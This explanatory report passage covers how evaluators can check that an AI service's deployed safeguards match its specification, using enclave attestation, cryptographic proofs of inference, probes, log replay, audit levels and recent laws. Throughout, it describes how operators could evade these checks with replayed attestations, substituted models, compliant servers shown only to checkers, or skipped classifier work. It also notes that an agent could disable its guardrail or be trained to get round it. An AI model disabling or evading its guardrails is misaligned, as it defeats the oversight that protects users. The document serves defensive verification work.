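The hardware then signs m and d together with a key that the operator can't extract. The user receives the signed statement with the response and checks that the signature is valid under the hardware platform's published key, that m is the value expected for f, and that d equals the hash of the request they sent and the response they received. If all three checks succeed and the hardware is sound, f ran in such an enclave and produced r from x.

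Users can work out the expected m only if the code of f is public. If the classifier is secret, an evaluator who has inspected the code and the build could publish the expected m. The commitment should also include a random number that the user chooses. Otherwise, the operator could answer a repeated question with an old response and its old attestation, which would still pass all three checks.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

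Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. In their threat model, a developer claims to run a public guardrail (a program that checks an agent's messages and actions) but skips, alters or misconfigures it. Users can't tell because the agent's code is private. The researchers put the guardrail in a wrapper program inside an enclave on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The wrapper loads the private agent only after the hardware has measured the wrapper, so the agent stays secret but all its inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail.

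The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification correctly failed in all ten runs with an altered line of guardrail code, all 100 with an altered byte in the attestation and all 100 with an altered response. These results confirm that the software was set up correctly. Different results were very unlikely, because changing a hashed or signed message breaks the check by design, and the researchers didn't attack the enclave itself.

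Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took about five. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over a 30-day month. That is 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, partly because the ordinary machine costs only about $7 a month.

One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples in the test (a recall of 0.54). The attestation would still have been valid for those examples, because it shows only that the guardrail ran. A malicious developer could also study the public guardrail and train an agent to get around it. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

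The attestation also proves only that the wrapper called Llama Guard, not that Llama Guard answered. The model was outside the enclave and the wrapper reached it through the OpenRouter gateway, so a provider could substitute another model. The agent is a further risk because the hardware doesn't measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might disable the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting developers to supplying prompts that can't execute.

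In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent provides an attestation when a user asks for one or when it classifies a question as important. The commitment covers the response but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present an attested "No" as the answer to a different question.

### Attestable audits

An enclave can also show that users are getting the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Both parties send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the score. The enclave signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the result in a transparency log. Later, a second enclave serves a model to users only if the model's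 hash matches the one in the log, and signs each answer.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. It had to use ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches their figures for ordinary processors without an enclave. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, about 48 times as much. They expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but at the time of writing such an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

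Their protocol also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the first derives from the second. But the two can behave differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An evaluator who requires the tested and deployed configurations to match should reject this option and insist on a single hash for both.

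### Trust in hardware makers and cloud providers

Every attestation is only as reliable as the company behind the hardware, and both prototypes rely on AWS to measure programs correctly and protect the signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues mention attacks that infer secrets from encrypted memory, disrupt a protected machine with malicious interrupts, and make two memory addresses refer to the same place. Because the measurement covers the enclave's software, users can at least refuse attestations from versions with known flaws.

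The signature isn't independent if the operator is also the cloud provider or the chip maker, because it then comes from the company under examination. An operator could run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but breaking any one maker's enclave would then expose the weights and test questions.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation ties verification to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That would complicate verification for a service like Claude, which runs on three kinds of hardware.

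### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference avoids this dependence on hardware makers. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. With each response, the developer proves that the committed weights produce that response from the request. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

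Such proofs express the computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points, so a verifier that checks a single random point from an enormous set will almost certainly catch a false computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) chooses many of these points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ and reports an error, roughly the chance that a false computation passes, of 2⁻¹⁰³.

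Sable can prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. They are therefore suited to open models, or to closed models whose auditors are allowed to see the weights.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that it developed with academic and industry partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, in the team's tests on Llama 4 Maverick, one GPU could prove about 110 tokens a second and checking a proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic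 creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's rate, that many tokens would take about nine seconds of GPU time.

FlashProve is still far from covering an ordinary chat. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only for models that use part of their network for each token, and requires the model to use whole-number arithmetic and choose words without randomness. Solberg says a proof checks a single token by default, although an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. An operator could also cut a reply short without failing the check.

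### Allowing for rounding

The whole-number requirement is a serious obstacle. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the rounding depends partly on the order in which a chip adds them. The same model can therefore give slightly different results on two honest runs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the model, and that none matched that version's most likely token at every position.

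Solberg reports that the most likely token differs between FlashProve's whole-number version of the model and the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If these differences were independent, the two models would give identical 100-token replies less than once in 1,000 times. An operator who wanted exact proofs would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its users.

Song instead proves the ordinary computation and allows for rounding. The prover picks random blocks of the computation and checks each against a reference that starts from the block's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. In calibration on five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of the main type. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. The largest model run through all its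 layers was Qwen3-4B, at a development setting. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its security analysis is unfinished.

Sampling also leaves room for cheating. If a share σ of the computation (measured by work) is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song sets σ at 0.5 by default, so an operator could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by about 6.6. Safety classifiers are often much smaller than the models they protect, so if one proof covered both, an operator might skip the whole classifier and stay within the tolerance.

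Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, take far fewer samples. The server commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a random output neuron j and checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where aᵢ are the values of the neurons that feed into j, wᵢⱼ the weights of the specified model, and φ a fixed function. The verifier then moves to one of those earlier neurons and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Following a whole path matters because differences between models tend to appear only in the later layers, so a check of one random neuron would often miss them.

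The method generates proofs for Llama-2-7B in milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. But it reveals part of the model, and its security argument covers only substitute models that behave substantially differently from the specified model. It might not cover a substitute with slightly weakened refusals.

The table gives the largest model and the cost for each approach. The costs are not directly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and baselines.

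| Approach | Largest model | Reported cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price | Yes, if the enclave holds |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | For Qwen2.5-32B, 41 to 50 times the computing time | No |
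| Proof that allows for rounding (Song) | Qwen3-4B | 450 seconds per proof for Qwen3-0.6B | Yes, by design |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds per proof | No |

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scales to Llama-2-70B by proving only a sample of the layers, but reports only one run at that size. Running without a GPU is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with 0.27 billion parameters.

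Like the tests of model identity, these proofs would miss the invented fault if the operator applied them only to the main model. The classifier needs its own commitment and proof, as Song notes for external classifiers in general. Song's proof shows that the operator holds a valid computation, but not when it ran. This hardly matters for a main model, since computing everything again later saves no money, but it matters a great deal for a classifier. The operator therefore also needs something to hold back each answer until the score exists, which an attested wrapper program could do.

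### What services offer in 2026

Companies already sell the components for attestation. AWS rents out enclaves, and Nvidia's H100 GPU supports them. Apple publishes the software behind its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can inspect it, and Schnabl and colleagues compare this arrangement to their own. Anthropic has also studied enclaves, but its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is about protecting weights and user data rather than showing customers which safeguards ran.

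Cryptographic proofs are at an earlier stage. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve. Its code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact, according to Ticong. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and published early test results for contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae reports a speed of 53 to 77 tokens a second and says the company hasn't released its code, so outsiders can't yet check the claim.

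An evaluator in late 2026 will therefore probably rely mainly on inspection and logs. The most practical request is probably an attested wrapper around the classifier, because it added modest delay in Jin and colleagues' prototype and needs far less computing power than a proof of the main model.

### The coverage problem

A certificate, whether an attestation or a proof, covers only the response it is attached to. Suppose that in the invented service, every server that calls the classifier attaches a certificate to each of its responses. Users then get 900,000 valid and accurate certificates a day. The other 100,000 responses, from servers that don't call the classifier, have no certificate, and a user who has never seen one may not notice that it is missing.

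Let c be the share of responses with a certificate and p the pass rate for harmful requests among them. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the overall pass rate lies between

c × p and c × p + (1 − c)

With c = 0.9 and p = 5%, this range runs from 4.5% to 14.5%. The actual rate is 14.5% because every harmful request without a certificate gets through. Raising coverage to 99.9% would lower the maximum to 5.1%, but high coverage offers no protection against attackers who find the uncertified route.

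To calculate c, the evaluator needs an independent source for the total number of responses, such as customers' bills. Otherwise, an operator who counted only responses from certified servers would report 100% coverage.

Certificates issued on request are weaker still, because the operator can send anyone who asks to a compliant server. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on phones and other devices, in which someone presents the approved model only for attestation and runs another the rest of the time. It counters this with protected software that monitors the memory holding the running model. A remote user cannot monitor an operator's servers this way.

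One solution is to require every response to carry a certificate. This would catch the invented fault, because users' software would reject the 100,000 uncertified responses and the operator would hear about the problem within minutes. Not every user would have to check. If software checked 0.1% of responses, it would flag about 100 missing certificates each day, provided the operator couldn't tell who was checking.

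The computing power needed would depend on the kind of certificate. At 98 milliseconds each, attestations for a million responses a day would take about 27 hours of machine time, so two enclaves could keep up. Proofs at FlashProve's current speed would need about 108 GPUs if every request used the full 1,024 tokens, and would produce nearly 19 terabytes of data a day. Many services stream an answer to the user as the model generates it, but a certificate for the whole answer can come only at the end. Jin and colleagues switched streaming off in their prototype.

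The check that rejects responses without a certificate belongs in software the operator doesn't control, because an operator that writes the app could make it accept everything. Rejecting every response without a certificate also means that any failure of the certificate system causes an outage. Operators will want an emergency exception, and one left on by mistake would again let responses through without certificates.

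The rule also doesn't help when the operator uses the system itself. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards for use inside OpenAI, where the company both sends the requests and receives the answers, so nobody outside would notice if the answers had no certificates. An evaluator would have to go back to examining the list of routes, the servers and the staff.

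## Stating the finding and keeping it valid

Most customers and regulators will read only a sentence or two of an evaluator's report. An evaluator who writes "the safeguards are as specified" makes a claim about every route, every server and every day, and no single method covers all of these. The finding should therefore state what the evaluator examined, when, and which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

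### Sentences that the evidence supports

Suppose the operator of the invented service repairs the routing fault, and every method of checking then gives a favourable result. The table shows the strongest claim each result supports, with all bounds at 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Strongest supported sentence | Scope and date | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome records: 90 days without a reported incident | "At most 33 harmful requests a day got past the classifier." | All routes, 1 January to 31 March | One pass in 1,000 leads to a report, and incidents are independent |
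| Outside probes: 5 of 100 passed | "The classifier lets through at most 10.2% of requests like our probes." | Ordinary accounts on the API, 1 April | The operator didn't recognise the probes, and each took its own route |
| Replay: no wrong passes among 180 harmful requests | "The service wrongly let through at most 1.7% of such requests." | Harmful requests that a screening model marked as suspicious, 1 to 10 April | The log is complete and unaltered, and the rebuilt configuration is correct |
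| Inspection: 25 of 100 servers, all correct | "Fewer than ten of the 100 servers skip version 4 of the classifier." | Servers chosen at random, 12 April | The list of servers is complete, and nobody prepared them for the visit |
| Attestation: valid certificates on 99.9% of responses | "Version 4 ran on at least 99.9% of requests before users got their answers." | All routes, 13 April | The hardware is sound, and customers' bills give the true number of responses |

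The sentence about outcomes would also have been true before the repair, when 14.5 harmful requests passed each day. The inspection result is still consistent with nine faulty servers, which would handle 9% of the traffic. Even with the attestation, 1,000 responses a day have no certificate, which is 100 times the agreed allowance for unscored requests.

The evaluator can close such gaps by combining methods. If the log contains a score for each of the 1,000 uncertified responses, the evaluator can report that version 4 ran on every request that day. The evaluator should also state that part of this evidence comes from the operator's own log.

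Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list what they did not examine and why, for instance because the company denied access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They recommend setting the criteria for success before the results are known, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections should go on record.

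### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to indicate this.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | API access to several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | All models, processes and relevant staff | Tamper-evident logs, deployment settings, company sites at short notice |
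| Methods | Capability tests, limited red-teaming | Repeating some of the company's own tests, comparing audited models with deployed ones | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |
| Can detect | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards |
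| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment | Problems in unsampled systems, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Estimated readiness | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

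Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's word that users get the system being audited. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check this themselves. The suggested method is to develop statistical signatures of the audited models and look for them in the deployed ones. Like other tests of model identity, this would miss the routing fault. An AAL-2 auditor should therefore also send harmful probes on every route, or look for missing scores in the samples of logs.

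The proposal's sample conclusions are suitably modest. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through the API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its release procedure. A customer couldn't learn from either conclusion that the deployed safeguards match those specified, so an auditor who has checked this needs to add it as a separate conclusion.

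### Pilots and objections

Brundage and colleagues count some recent assessments as AAL-1. As of November 2026, no auditor appears to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit, although the estimated date for readiness has passed. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes standards but doesn't perform audits.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a similar process on two smaller systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Their process combined staff interviews, a scoring rubric and a report template, and they also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the process identifies problems specific to each system. But the researchers applied their own framework, and neither tool has safeguards comparable to a frontier chatbot's.

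A commercial scheme comes closer to testing what users get. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched a test of finished applications built on language models, including their prompts and guardrails, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The test can measure qualities such as factual consistency and toxicity. A good score would be evidence that the safeguards work, but not that their configuration matches the one originally specified.

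*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* objects that the AAL scheme leaves open who will carry out the audits and on what basis, and argues that the companies under audit should not fund them. Several of the AAL proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. This is a good reason for someone else to check the estimates of cost and readiness, but it doesn't weaken the argument for grading audits.

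Another objection, about the science of evaluation, is serious for any forecast of how an AI agent will behave but matters less for configuration match. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, explains that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Configuration match, however, concerns past events, such as whether a classifier scored a particular request, which a verifier can check in a reliable log.

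### How a sound finding expires

Suppose the evaluator inspects the invented service on 12 April and finds every server correct. On 20 April, engineers replace ten servers with new ones that have the old, faulty start-up settings. The report is still accurate about 12 April, but the routing fault is back.

Configuration drift can involve very small changes. Brundage and colleagues mention relaxing a filter's threshold, giving the model a new tool, and changing the routing rules for some users or at certain times of day. If an operator makes a relevant change on 2% of days, independently of earlier changes, the chance that it has made none t days after the test is 0.98ᵗ. That is 55% after 30 days, 16% after 90 and less than 0.1% after a year. Most of the changes may be harmless, but the evaluator can't know this without checking them.

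Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that findings about a model's behaviour expire fastest, because jailbreaks and models change quickly. They expect findings about access controls and logging to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest. This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic's routing fault shows that the systems around a model can also change within days.

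### Validity conditions and triggers

To keep a finding current, the evaluator first attaches validity conditions to it, which are the facts that must stay true for the finding to hold. For the invented service, these are the hashes of the model, system prompt and classifier, the threshold of 0.8, the start-up and routing settings, and the lists of routes and exemptions. Brundage and colleagues call for "live certification", in which a material change flags or downgrades a certificate until somebody reviews it.

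Next, the evaluator and the operator agree on which changes trigger which tests.

| Change | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| New classifier version or threshold | Replays a saved sample of requests and sends harmful probes on every route |
| New servers or routing rules | Sends the harmless test phrase on every route and counts missing scores |
| New reseller or other route | Runs the full set of probes on that route |
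| New or wider exemption | Compares the list of exempt accounts with the specification |
| New model or system prompt | Repeats the tests of model identity and trained refusals |
| Monitoring outage or change in logging | Checks how the service handled requests during the gap |
| Newly published jailbreak | Repeats the tests of effectiveness, while the finding of a match stands |

Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system must be to require a new audit. This matters less when verifying a configuration match than when assessing overall risk, because any difference in a specified hash or setting ends the match. The evaluator can often handle a small difference by repeating one test and updating the finding.

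Triggers work only for changes that the operator notices and reports. They would have covered the routine load-balancing change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault, but not the original misrouting, which nobody had noticed. The evaluator therefore also needs scheduled probes, and the finding needs an expiry date in case the probes stop.

### False alarms from daily tests

The 53-probe test for the routing fault has a power of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of just under 5%. An evaluator who ran it every day would flag an unchanged service about 18 times a year (0.05 × 365). Running it daily on each combination of three routes and four account types would produce about 219 false alarms a year, or about four a week. Staff who have investigated that many false alarms may well ignore a real one.

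Every remedy affects how long a real fault goes unnoticed. Let T be the number of days between tests and w the chance that one test detects the fault. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, the average delay is

T × (1/w − 1/2)

because on average the fault starts halfway between two tests, and detecting it takes 1/w tests. The table compares five schedules for a single route and account type. While the routing fault lasts, 9.5 more harmful requests get past the classifier each day than the specification allows.

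| Schedule | False alarms per year | Average delay in days | Extra harmful requests that pass before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 probes daily, flag at six passes | 18 | 0.75 | 7 |
| The same test once a week | 2.5 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 53 probes daily, flag at 11 passes | 0.02 | 6.8 | 65 |
| 53 probes daily, with 53 new ones after a flag | 0.85 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Harmless test phrase 29 times daily | 0.1 | 0.55 | 5 |

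The stricter threshold divides a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole year among 365 tests. It almost eliminates false alarms, but each day's test detects the fault only 14% of the time. Sending a second set of probes whenever the first set raises a flag works much better, since a faithful service rarely fails twice in a row. The second set must contain new requests, because a classifier that gives the same text the same score would repeat the first result.

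The test phrase works best because a service within its agreed allowance almost never fails to block it. It can't replace harmful probes, but the evaluator could send it daily from ordinary accounts and use harmful probes less often. Sending fewer harmful probes would also make the accounts less conspicuous.

None of these schedules would reliably catch a fault that lasts an hour. To catch one, somebody has to continuously count missing scores in the live log.

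### Internal and outside auditors

A company's internal audit department is well placed to watch that log. Internal auditors report to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Gomez and colleagues describe audits that test whether access controls, monitoring and logging work in live production, which comes close to checking deployed safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets companies decide who does this work, so a company could meet the requirement without testing the deployed system.

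Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. Internal staff could run the daily checks, while the outside specialists choose some of the probes and examine the alarms.

Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest when the company they examine pays them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on one AI company. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, a valuable client. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, uses the same case to show that a single fraud can destroy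 an auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be honest. Both are right about Andersen, but it was punished only after Enron had collapsed.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and would make payment independent of the result. Even then, an auditor may hope for another contract. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. Specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier AI companies.

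### Laws and pledges

Illinois is the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

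The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements and assess its internal controls. The audit provisions don't mention testing deployed safeguards. But the developer has to follow its framework, so if the framework requires a classifier on every request, the auditor has good grounds to ask whether the classifier runs. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include serving logs, though a developer might argue that policies and test reports are enough. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues point out that sufficiently detailed criteria don't yet exist for frontier AI. An annual audit would also miss most drift unless somebody monitored the service between audits.

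California has started by regulating auditors. A law enacted in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess the controls, processes or systems that AI developers need for compliance with state law. They must report whether the company has followed its internal safety protocols, if these fall within the audit's scope. They must also describe any gaps in their evidence or access, which should discourage them from concluding more than the evidence supports. However, the law doesn't require any company to commission an audit or any auditor to test a deployed system.

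A companion law, SB 813, has the state convene working groups on standards and procedures for these auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. The groups could include a check of deployed safeguards in those standards.

At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor who only reviewed documents and interviewed staff could fit that description. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

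Anthropic also committed in September to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. How much these pledges help in checking deployed safeguards depends on the access the evaluators get. In the invented service, an evaluator who could read the live log would see unscored answers on the first day of the fault, while one who could only attend safety meetings would hear about the classifier that managers believe is running.
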